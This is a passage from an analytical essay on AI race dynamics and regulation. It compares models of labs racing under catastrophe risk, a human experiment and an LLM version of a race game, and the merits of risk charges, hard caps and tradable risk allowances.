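| 15 | 2.8 percent | 0.58 percent |
| 16 | 4.5 percent | 0.93 percent |
| 17 | 8.4 percent | 1.8 percent |
| 18 | 22 percent | 4.6 percent |

In the 75 percent case, the cap doesn't bind until month 12. Each lab's hazard averages about 0.8 percent a month over the first 15 months, which is under the cap, and about 12 percent a month over the last three. Those three months account for three quarters of the summed hazard. Progress speeds up so much near the end that the labs cover the second half of the distance, on Gan's measure of capability, in about three months.

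A developer could therefore obey the cap for almost a year without changing its plans. By month 18, when the prize is closest, it would have to keep the hazard below a twentieth of the level it would otherwise choose. The regulator would have little time to notice the hazard rising. In month 18, a regulator using a month-old estimate would put the hazard at 8.4 percent when it was actually 22 percent.

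In the 25 percent case, the cap binds in the last two months, but a regulator who looked only at averages would think that it never binds, because the average over the whole takeoff is only 0.5 percent a month. Even if the total risk were 10 percent, each lab's risk would reach about 1.7 percent in the final month on the same path. The risk of the whole takeoff would have to be below about 6 percent for the cap never to bind, and labs might then go faster than the path assumes.

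The timing depends on another of Gan's assumptions, that three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability range. If each step in capability were equally dangerous and the total stayed at 75 percent, the labs would pass 1 percent in month 7 instead of month 12. The risk in the final month would be lower, at about 12 percent per lab.

### Does adding labs make it worse?

Gan finds that two racing labs would each put 11 percent of their compute into research, with a total risk of 53 percent. With three labs, each would put in 50 percent and the total risk would be 75 percent. With four, each would put in 95 percent and the total risk would be 81 percent. Each extra lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and it also reduces the share of the industry's hazard that any one lab counts as its own.

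Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share of them into speed, which raises the chance that AGI ends in disaster.

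When more than a critical number of firms compete, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained why in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

Whether giving each firm more resources is dangerous depends on the same critical number of firms. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. Above that number they also make it riskier, but below it they can make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work while also moving faster. A law that simply restricts computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry of two or three labs. If assessors can estimate the risk, a risk cap would avoid that problem, because it leaves each lab free to spend more on safety.

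*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper Polborn wrote alone, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, players choose how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology that becomes catastrophic beyond some unknown point. Looser restrictions make a player more likely to win. If the players fear catastrophe much more than they value winning, they are most reckless when there are two of them, and adding more makes everyone more careful.

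The models differ in how they combine the danger from several developers. In Polborn's model, the danger depends only on the loosest restrictions any player adopts. A player that loosens its restrictions further than the rest raises the danger for everyone and faces the full increase itself, however many rivals it has. The benefit of a small step ahead also shrinks as the number of players, N, grows. It is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 with two players and 0.16 with five. In Gan's model, the labs' hazards add up, and each lab discounts its own contribution.

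Gan also tries a version in which every new lab adds its own hazard instead of splitting a fixed total. Labs may then slow down as more of them enter, as in Polborn's model, but the total risk still rises throughout the range Gan tested, from one to five labs.

How a legislature should write the cap depends on how the labs' hazards combine. If they add up, the limit for each lab has to tighten as the industry grows, but if the total risk depends only on the most reckless lab, the same limit works for any number of labs.

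### Releasing AI too early

A lab can also create risk by releasing a finished model before testing it properly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that each have an AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product now or test it for a period first. An early release reveals for certain whether the product is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it isn't. If only one firm releases early and its product is safe, that firm keeps more than half the market afterwards.

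This invented example shows how competition can bring a product's release forward. Suppose a firm with no competitors earns 1 in each period from a safe product. There is a 10 percent chance that the product is unsafe, and the firm would then owe 10 in liability. If the firm releases it untested, it loses 0.1 on average (0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1). It can avoid that loss by waiting for a test that catches every unsafe product.

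But suppose a firm with a head start would keep 70 percent of the market instead of 50. If the two products' risks are independent, both products are safe 81 percent of the time, so the head start is worth 0.2 × 0.81, or about 0.16. That is more than 0.1, so the firm releases early. Its rival does the same, neither gets a head start, and each ends up 0.05 worse off than if both had waited. A rule that made both test first would leave both better off.

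With a liability of 11.5, a firm that releases early alone loses 0.25, more than the head start is worth. If both firms release early, they share the market and each expects to lose only 0.125. Each firm therefore releases early only if it expects its rival to do so. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

Researchers have found that a race to release is more likely when the two products tend to have the same flaws. A head start helps a developer only if both products turn out to be safe, and this happens more often when they tend to be safe or unsafe together. Many AI systems are built with similar methods or on the same few underlying models, so shared flaws may be the usual case.

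Competition can also lead to fewer early releases than would be best for the firms themselves. This happens when the chance of an unsafe product is high enough that each firm prefers to let its rival release first and learn from the result. At still higher risk, neither firm releases early, which is also what they would do if they coordinated.

### Does danger slow the race?

In Choi and colleagues' model, enough danger stops labs from rushing. Gan's model and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* give results in the same direction. In Gan's model, V rises in proportion to the total hazard, so for a given prize, labs go more slowly when the technology is more dangerous.

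*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* disagrees, because in its model a player that waits gets almost nothing if its rival succeeds and suffers the same ruin if its rival fails. Players may therefore deploy even at an expected loss. The paper calls the conditions under which they do so the "suicide region" and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

*Strategic Preemption* contrasts this with a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint is stable if the loss from misaligned AI exceeds the gain from being first. Players in that study decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. In *Strategic Preemption*, the race is already under way and each player assumes its rival is speeding up.

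The models' results differ mainly because of what each assumes one developer's delay achieves. In Gan's model, each lab creates a third of the hazard and can reduce its share by slowing down, so more danger gives it more reason to slow. In *Strategic Preemption*, a player that holds back doesn't reduce the danger, because its rival goes ahead and creates the same danger. Gan's assumption suits labs that each run their own risky training for months, while the one in *Strategic Preemption* suits a last step that one developer will take if another does not.

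The two papers also differ on how small disasters affect the race. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm whose release causes harm withdraws the product, and its rival becomes more cautious because its own product may well have the same flaw. In *Strategic Preemption*, a disaster short of extinction does not slow anyone down, because the winner would still take nearly the whole prize.

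## Would developers stay under the cap without a law?

A catastrophe would end a developer's profits, so even a company that cared only about money would have a reason to slow down once racing became dangerous enough. It could also expect its rivals to see the same danger. The labs in Gan's model have this motive too, but their pace is fixed, so none can make slowing down conditional on the others doing the same.

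The strongest case for self-restraint comes from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment. Each firm may hold back because it expects that its rival would otherwise start racing. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they also counted some of the harm to society.

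### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that races for a year gains one unit. The safety threshold is the highest capability that safety research and public institutions can currently handle. It rises by g units a year, where g is between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on what the firms do. If g is 0.5, safety research needs two years to catch up with one year of racing.

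The hazard depends only on the leading firm. It is zero while that firm is at or below the threshold and positive above it, and it may grow the further the firm goes past the threshold. As in Gan's model, a pause doesn't end the danger at once. Here it lasts until safety research catches up.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises by a for each unit of its own capability and falls by b for each unit of its rival's. They assume that a is larger than b, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Unlike Gan's race, theirs has no finish line or prize for arriving first.

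The paper compares two profiles, or patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, firms that are level at the threshold both advance at speed g, so the hazard stays at zero. If one firm is behind, it races, and the leader chooses when to stop and let it catch up.

### When pacing pays

Suppose the two firms are level at the threshold, and the hazard above it is constant at h per year. Let r be the yearly discount rate. If both firms pace, their profits grow at g(a − b) a year and nothing threatens them. As a multiple of its current annual profit, each firm's future is then worth:

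pacing value = 1 / [r − g(a − b)]

If both race, profits grow at the full rate of a − b, but the firms risk losing everything at a rate of h:

racing value = 1 / [r + h − (a − b)]

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger. The discount rate cancels out, which leaves:

h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

For example, if g is 0.5 and a − b is 0.10 a year, profits grow by 10 percent a year when both firms race. Pacing halves that to 5 percent. Racing together therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth a year, so it is worth more than pacing only if the hazard is below 5 percent a year, or about 0.4 percent a month.

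The hazard may rise as firms move further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh account for this with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same as it is under the rising one. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by two thirds of a percentage point with every year of racing. For firms with a discount rate of 15 percent, the effective hazard is about 5 percent a year, and they would be about indifferent between racing and staying under the cap. At a discount rate of 30 percent, firms give less weight to the dangerous later years, so the effective hazard is only 2.7 percent and they would prefer to race.

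### Why both firms may race when both would rather pace

The formula compares the firms' payoffs if they act together, but each firm controls only its own speed. There is therefore one cutoff for pacing to be an equilibrium and another for racing.

Pacing is an equilibrium if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(a − b), the same figure as before. A firm that races while its rival paces becomes the leader, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race and earns at least as much, because its rival is no further ahead. Each firm can therefore guarantee itself the racing value by racing. If that is more than the pacing value, neither will keep pacing.

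Racing remains an equilibrium up to a higher hazard, (1 − g)a. Suppose a firm at the threshold has a small lead over a rival that will race no matter what. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold for a month, it avoids a month of hazard but gives up half a month of progress (with g at 0.5). If a is 0.3, that lowers its later profits by 1.25 percent. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if the month's hazard exceeds 1.25 percent, which is equivalent to 15 percent a year.

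The table shows this calculation for a = 0.3, b = 0.2, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 15 percent, all of which are invented numbers. The values in the table are multiples of a firm's current annual profit.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
| 10 percent a year | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
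| 20 percent a year | 4 | 10 | Pacing only |

At 10 percent a year, each firm would be 50 percent better off if both slowed down. Racing is still an equilibrium, because a firm that slows down alone gives up part of its lead and gets only a short period of safety before its rival catches up and the race resumes.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes an example with different numbers, in which the leader starts at the threshold and its rival starts slightly behind. If the leader slows down and the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. In the same example, two firms that both start at the threshold would each be 16 percent better off if both slowed down. Each firm's best choice therefore depends on what it believes the other will do.

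The range of hazards in which both outcomes are possible is (1 − g)b wide, or 10 percentage points in the table's example. The range grows with b, the damage one firm's progress does to the other's profits. Firms that mostly take customers from each other are therefore more likely to get stuck in a race that neither wants.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall from 5 and 15 percent a year to 2 and 6 percent. But if the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms, because the firms then climb above the threshold so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up.

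### Starting too far ahead

Even when pacing is an equilibrium, the firms may not start. If both are already well above the threshold, they must first pause until safety research catches up. During the pause they lose growth, and the hazard continues.

In the table's middle row, with a hazard of 10 percent a year, a pause is worth more than racing only if it lasts less than about 3.2 years. If safety research needs longer, both firms prefer to race, and the pacing profile has them do so. A delay in starting can therefore remove the firms' self-interested reason for restraint.

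The firms' most profitable agreement may not be the safest either. When racing and pacing are both equilibria and the discount rate plus the hazard is less than a, as in the middle row, Fudenberg and Koh find another equilibrium that pays both firms more than pacing does. The firms take turns developing above the threshold, and each tolerates the other's turn because its own will come. The firms are cooperating, but they expose everyone to a hazard that pacing would avoid.

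### What this means for a cap

Neither cutoff depends on how many people a catastrophe would kill. In the model, a firm loses only its future profits in a catastrophe, so a hazard too low to make firms slow down can still be far too high for a legislator. At 3 percent a year, for example, racing is the only equilibrium in the table, yet the cumulative risk over ten years is 26 percent.

A hazard of 3 percent a year would comply with a cap of 1 percent a month, but with some other values of g, a and b, firms would exceed it. Suppose safety research moves at a tenth of racing speed, and racing together raises profits by 15 percent a year. Pacing is then an equilibrium only if the hazard reaches 13.5 percent a year. If the law allowed the whole industry 1 percent a month, or 12 percent a year, firms facing a hazard of 13 percent a year would race and break the limit.

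When pacing and racing are both equilibria, whether a cap constrains the firms depends on which one they are in. Firms that pace create no hazard, so they comply with any cap, but the same firms may exceed it if they race. In the table's example, racing creates a hazard of 14 percent a year, which would break an industry cap of 12 percent, even though both firms would prefer that they both pace.

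A law could then work by changing what the firms expect of each other. If it led both to pace, neither would gain by speeding up, as long as each expected its rival to respond by racing. The law might need only modest penalties, and the firms might keep pacing after it expired. Each firm would have to see what the other is doing, so pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities. If the hazard were below the pacing cutoff, the law would, for as long as it lasted, have to keep both firms from doing what they prefer.

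Nobody has measured a, b or g for AI companies, so it is hard to say which case applies to them. Gan's scenarios give a rough idea of the values at which racing could remain an equilibrium. A 75 percent risk over 18 months is equivalent to a constant hazard of 92 percent a year. At that hazard, with g at 0.5, a year at full speed would have to multiply a firm's profit more than sixfold while its rival stood still. In Gan's version with a 25 percent risk, the hazard is 19 percent a year, and a profit increase of about 47 percent would be enough.

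The two models can therefore predict different behavior for the same danger. In Gan's model, labs race at 75 percent because they compete for a single large prize and can't respond to each other along the way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, and a lead brings only a steady advantage. Their model also makes restraint easier by assuming that both firms know a threshold below which development is perfectly safe. Real developers don't know whether such a threshold exists or where it is.

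### A race that people can play

Because researchers can't observe AI companies racing under different levels of hazard, they have studied what people choose in a simplified race. The game comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Players advance through a series of development steps. Safe players give up some of their payoff and move at speed 1, while unsafe players keep that payoff and move at a higher speed, s. An unsafe player may suffer a setback and lose its gains, with a probability p that depends on how often it played unsafely.

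Han and colleagues study which strategies spread through a population when players imitate those who do well. The three strategies are always acting safely, never acting safely, and starting safely and then copying the opponent's last move. If the race is short and the final prize is large, two boundaries divide the outcomes.

If everyone is unsafe, they all reach the prize s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Everyone does better by being safe when s(1 − p) is less than 1, or:

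p > 1 − 1/s

But safe behaviour spreads only at a higher risk. Suppose a player is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe opponent. An unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe opponent and half of it from an unsafe one. A safe player gets half from a safe opponent and nothing from an unsafe one. Being unsafe therefore wins three times as much of the prize on average, and safe behaviour spreads only when 3s(1 − p) is less than 1:

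p > 1 − 1/(3s)

When unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, these boundaries are 33 and 78 percent. In that range, all players would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone and argue that regulation helps there. Above 78 percent, players choose safety without regulation, and below 33 percent, a safety rule would leave them worse off on average. If the race is long enough for the gains along the way to outweigh the final prize, safe behaviour can prevail at lower risk.

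### What people chose

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game online for money. They recruited 471 participants and analysed the choices of 338, excluding the rest for reasons such as running out of time, failing a comprehension test or having an opponent drop out.

Each participant played a company in a two-player race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

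Only players who won the race risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The more often a winner had chosen Unsafe, the higher the risk. For a winner who had chosen Unsafe every time, it was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

If each player must play either Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round, four expected payoffs determine the equilibria. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and p is the maximum chance of a setback.

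| Your strategy | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

A player facing a Safe rival gets 59 from playing Safe and 121.6 × (1 − p) from playing Unsafe, where p is the maximum risk, so mutual safety is an equilibrium when p is at least 0.515. A player facing an Unsafe rival gets 5.4 from playing Safe and 68 × (1 − p) from playing Unsafe, so mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium when p is at most 0.921. Both equilibria exist between these values, as they do at intermediate hazards in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent were both in this range.

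Participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference, although they had predicted before the experiment that the higher risk would lead people to choose Unsafe less often. The data also didn't support their prediction that people's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose Unsafe.

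The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. That is significantly more, but the researchers added this group after seeing the first results. About 69 percent of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent, so the groups differed in more than the risk they faced.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe roughly doubled after the rival had chosen it. This fits the idea that people hold back as long as others do, which Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium requires. It also shows how one unsafe choice can lead to another.

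The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The researchers looked for these effects only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

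### Small breaches and a large prize

The thresholds of 0.515 and 0.921 apply only if players must stick to one action. Real participants could switch, and when players can switch, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels tested. A player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe afterwards beats an always-Safe rival by half a step and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one Unsafe choice creates only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 units instead of the 59 from always choosing Safe.

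Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add strategies that copy the rival's last move. At maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent, play is always unsafe after the first round in every equilibrium they find among these strategies. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start Safe and then copy each other, so both stay Safe throughout.

At 90 percent, two players who stayed Safe could expect 59 units each, while two who were always Unsafe could expect only 6.8. Participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time, and many pairs failed to reach the safe outcome. The researchers could match the observed rates only by assuming a lot of randomness and players who were only weakly drawn to strategies that earn more.

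### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Fernández Domingos and Han co-authored the paper, so it isn't a fully independent replication. The team first re-analysed the human data and got almost exactly the published results.

The models differed greatly in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, their average rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33 percent, and humans averaged 56 percent. Individual people varied widely, but runs of the same model tended to be similar.

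The models also differed in how they responded to risk. When the maximum risk rose from 10 to 90 percent, Gemini 3 Flash went from always choosing Unsafe to choosing it 54 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 12 to 15 percent of the time at every level. Pham and colleagues found no steady increase or decrease in Unsafe choices as the number of players grew from three to five.

These results are weak evidence of how companies would behave, because the prompt can change them so much. A model's rate of Unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher when the researchers told it to act as the boldest executive than when they told it to act as the most cautious one. The human participants' measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

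The models may not have understood the game either. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't one of the seven they compared with humans. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 percent of those about the expected payoff.

### From the game to companies

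The human experiment tests the assumption that people will find a safe equilibrium if one exists and pays well. Many participants raced even though they could see their rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round, which is more than AI companies know about each other. But the participants were strangers who couldn't talk, and they played the game only once, for about £2. Company executives have advisers, months to think and many chances to learn how their rivals respond.

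The danger in the experiment was also private, in that a setback harmed only the player who suffered it, and a player who lost the race could not suffer one. An AI catastrophe would destroy the company in second place too, so that company would have more reason to hold back and to want the leader to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh's case for restraint depends on that shared loss, which the experiment leaves out.

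The experiment also cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition, because every participant had a rival and the prize for winning never changed. A comparison group developing alone, or competing for a smaller prize, would have helped measure that. Another group could have played under a limit on Unsafe choices that the researchers later lifted. If those players had kept choosing Safe afterwards, that would have been some evidence that a temporary cap can move competitors to the safer equilibrium.

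## What changes when the limit is a hard constraint and not a penalty?

A government that wants labs to take less risk than they would choose can charge them for risk or forbid it above some level. The two methods can produce the same pace of development, but they fail in different ways. We can compare them by extending Gan's model of three racing labs, in which full speed carries a 75 percent risk. Gan's paper includes neither a charge nor a cap on hazard, so the two extensions below and the figures calculated from them are not from the paper.

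### Charging for risk

In Gan's model, racing labs slow down until V, the fall in total hazard from one more month of delay, equals Nr + k(N − 1)p. With three labs, that threshold is 8.25 percent a month. Under a common rule, they would slow down until V reached 0.25 percent.

Suppose the government charges each lab for the hazard that its own work creates. The lab already loses something from that hazard, since a catastrophe would destroy its business, and the charge adds t times as much. With t = 2, a lab that adds 1 percentage point of hazard loses about 1 percent of its expected payoff to the danger and another 2 percent to the charge. Slowing down now saves the lab 1 + t times as much as before, so the racing condition becomes:

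(1 + t)V = Nr + k(N − 1)p

This assumes that every lab pays the same rate, that the charge is a share of the lab's expected payoff, and that assessors measure hazard correctly. It also keeps Gan's assumptions that each lab's research share stays constant and that V is higher when labs do more research.

The textbook charge for pollution makes a polluter pay for the harm it does to others. Here that means t = 2, because a lab's hazard threatens each of its two rivals as much as it threatens the lab. V then falls to 2.75 percent, and the total risk falls from 75 to 33 percent. The total stays above the common rule's 6 percent because the labs still compete for the prize.

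To reach the common rule's outcome, 1 + t has to be 33, so t is about 32. One percentage point of hazard would then reduce a lab's expected payoff by about 27 percent. Even at the common rule's very slow pace, each lab would create 2 percentage points of hazard over the takeoff and lose nearly half of its expected payoff.

As in the example of the Fast and Careful labs, the regulator needs to know how large the prize is. Suppose it sets t at 2 because it thinks the prize is half of everything the labs stand to gain. If the prize is actually three quarters, the labs race harder and the risk is 45 percent instead of 33 percent. If the prize is a quarter, the risk is 20 percent. So if the regulator misjudges either the prize or k, the risk of catastrophe will differ from what it expected.

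A very high charge is less sensitive to this mistake. With t at 32, a prize of three quarters would raise the risk only from 6 to about 7 percent. But setting such a charge would be politically difficult, because it would be 16 times as high as the harm to the other labs would justify.

### Forbidding risk above a limit

If the law caps each lab's hazard at the level that a charge of t = 2 would have produced, a lab in Gan's model may use at most 3.1 percent of its compute to make models more capable. At that pace, V is 2.75 percent a month, and a lab would choose further delay only if V were above 8.25 percent. Each lab would therefore like to go faster, which the law forbids, and would do worse by going slower, so it is an equilibrium for all three labs to stay at the limit.

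The argument requires that a lab's payoff is still rising at the limit, and that it rises throughout the permitted range while the lab's rivals stay at the limit. Both conditions hold here. If all three labs shared any slower pace, each would gain by speeding up, so the only equilibrium in which they go at the same pace is at the limit.

In at least one version of the model, the payoff doesn't rise throughout the permitted range. In Gan's version with a nine-month takeoff, V peaks when labs spend 16 percent of their compute on research. With k fitted to a pace of 50 percent, a lab whose rivals go at that pace does best by racing at the maximum or by slowing almost to zero. A cap at 50 percent would rule out racing at the maximum, so the lab would slow almost to zero.

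The table compares the charge and the cap for three sizes of prize.

| Prize as a share of the stakes | Risk with no rule | Risk with a charge of t = 2 | Risk with the cap | Shadow price of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 49 percent | 20 percent | 33 percent | 0.6 |
| 50 percent | 75 percent | 33 percent | 33 percent | 2 |
| 75 percent | 81 percent | 45 percent | 33 percent | 3.4 |

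With a cap, the size of the prize has no effect on the risk as long as the cap still binds and the labs obey it. It affects the shadow price, which is what a lab would pay for a small loosening of the cap:

shadow price = [Nr + k(N − 1)p] / V − 1

Here V is evaluated at the capped pace. Solving the earlier equation for t gives the same expression, so the shadow price of a cap equals the charge that would bring the labs to the same pace. A cap strict enough to reproduce the common rule has a shadow price of about 32, which means a lab would give up roughly 3 percent of its expected payoff for permission to add another tenth of a percentage point of hazard.

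These results apply to a cap that limits a single pace for the whole takeoff. A monthly cap binds mainly near the end, so its shadow price would be highest then.

### Does a cap make labs compete on safety?

The best argument that caps and competition are compatible is that a lab at its risk limit can go faster only if it becomes safer. The prize that drives the race would then also give labs a reason to invest in safety work.

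*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works out how fast a lab at its risk limit may train new models. The hazard from running the current model uses up part of the limit, and the lab may train only as fast as the rest allows. Suppose that running and training each use half of the limit, and that safety research then cuts both hazards by 20 percent. Running the current model now uses 40 percent of the limit, which leaves 60 percent for training. Training at the old pace would use only 40 percent, so the 20 percent cut in hazard lets the lab train 50 percent faster.

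According to the AI Futures Project, a lab might earn such an increase by giving up long chains of AI reasoning that people can't interpret, using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, or naming a person with the authority to withdraw a dangerous model. Each of these measures costs money or reduces performance, so a lab in an open race may fall behind if it adopts them when its competitors don't.

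But a lab under a binding cap also uses its safety gains to speed up. Without a cap, labs use only part of the gain this way. Gan finds that if safety research were 25 percent more productive, the risk at full speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent, but racing labs would speed up and raise it to 66 percent. Under a binding cap, labs use the whole gain, because they speed up until the monthly hazard is back at the limit. The total risk may still fall, since a faster takeoff means fewer months at the limit, but the risk in each of those months stays at the legal maximum.

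Competition rewards a lab for persuading its assessors as much as for becoming safer. If the lab in the example convinces its assessors to lower their estimate by 20 percent without becoming any safer, it is also allowed to go 1.5 times as fast. Its true hazard would then be 125 percent of the limit. A lab will spend on whichever method lowers the estimate more cheaply, so the cap improves safety only to the extent that real improvements sway assessors more than good arguments do. The AI Futures Project also warns that a badly run cap could crowd out rules that are harder to game.

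A charge has the same problem, because the lab's bill depends on the same estimate. When a charge and a cap lead to the same pace, a small reduction in the estimate is worth the same to the lab under both.

### One limit for the whole industry

The cap so far applies to each lab separately. If it covered the industry's total hazard instead, each lab's permitted choices would depend on how much risk its rivals create.

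Economists analyse such cases with the generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching to another choice that is still permitted given what the others are doing. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that such equilibria exist under fairly general conditions. In 1965 J. B. Rosen studied games in which all the players share one constraint, as they would under an industry cap. *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* (Calderón and Cotrina, 2023) shows that Rosen's existence result follows from Arrow and Debreu's.

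Imposing a shared constraint on all nations, for instance by treaty, can guarantee that an equilibrium exists (*Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization*, 2021).

Under an industry cap, whether an equilibrium exists is a smaller problem than how many there are. Suppose labs A and B share a risk limit of 2 percent a month. Each would like to take more risk, but the more it already takes, the less it values a further increase. In this invented example, a further percentage point is worth 8 − 2a billion dollars to A, where a is A's own monthly risk in percent, and 5 − 2b billion to B, where b is B's.

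| Risk taken by A and B | Value of a further point to A | Value of a further point to B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 percent | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| 1.75 and 0.25 percent | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 1 and 1 percent | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| 0.25 and 1.75 percent | $7.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 0 and 2 percent | $8 billion | $1 billion |

Every row is an equilibrium, and so is every other split that adds up to 2 percent. Neither lab wants to take less risk, and neither may take more unless the other takes less. The total risk is the same in each case, but which lab is likely to win the race depends on the split.

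An industry-wide cap with no rule for dividing it could therefore start a new race. A lab that commits early to a large training run would use up most of the limit, leaving its rival with whatever remained. A separate cap for each lab avoids this, because one lab's early run doesn't reduce another's allowance.

Rosen proposed a way to pick one equilibrium, called the normalised equilibrium, in which the players' shadow prices on the shared limit are in a fixed ratio. *On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria* (2022) explains that these shadow prices are the same if all players have equal weight. In the table, equal weights select the split of 1.75 and 0.25 percent. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) gives conditions under which each set of weights has only one normalised equilibrium.

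Nothing makes real labs arrive at that split by themselves. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) calls it one of many possible solutions and gives an example in which one driver fails to block another, a choice no driver would reasonably make. An institution has to bring the split about, and a market is the obvious candidate.

### Trading allowances for risk

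The government could issue allowances that add up to 2 percent a month and let labs buy and sell them. Suppose that A and B each start with 1 percent. At that level, A values additional allowances at $6 billion per percentage point and B values them at $3 billion, so both gain if B sells some to A. They stop trading when A has 1.75 percent and B has 0.25 percent, because both then value allowances at $4.5 billion per point. If that is the market price, A pays B about $3.4 billion for allowances that are worth $3.9 billion to A and $2.8 billion to B.

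Trading also gives labs a reason to be safer than their allowance requires. A lab that reduces its hazard cheaply can sell its unused allowance. Under a fixed cap without trading, it could use that allowance only to develop AI faster.

Allowances are a hard constraint only if labs can't pay to exceed them. *Comparison of Tax and Cap-and-Trade Carbon Pricing Schemes* (2025) models a market in which companies pay a penalty for emissions that their certificates don't cover. Expected emissions in this market are higher than the number of certificates, and companies do equally well on average under a tax set to reach the same expected emissions. A risk market that let labs pay a penalty for exceeding their allowances would likewise let total risk go above the limit whenever the prize was large enough.

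A race makes trading harder in other ways. The example assumes that neither lab cares how fast the other goes. But selling allowances to A would speed up a rival that may beat B, so B would ask for more than $2.8 billion or refuse to sell. A might also buy allowances it doesn't need, to hold B back.

The assessors may also underestimate the risk at some labs more than at others. If A's true hazard is twice the estimate, the trade raises the true total from 3 to 3.75 percent a month, although the official total stays at 2. Such trades may be common, because a lab whose risk is underestimated can do more with each allowance and so values it more. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* makes the related point that fixed quantities can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. A point of estimated risk at one lab is a perfect substitute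 for a point at another only if the assessors are equally accurate about both.

A regulator would also have to decide whether labs may save unused allowances for later, which *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* recommends for pollutants that accumulate. Hazard accumulates similarly, since a percentage point in month 3 adds as much to the cumulative risk as one in month 18. But on the full-speed path in Gan's model, a lab capped at 1 percent a month uses only about 4 of the 11 points it is allowed in the first 11 months. It could save almost 7 points and use them near the end, so the monthly cap would slow the lab less in the most dangerous months.

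### What happens when a new lab enters?

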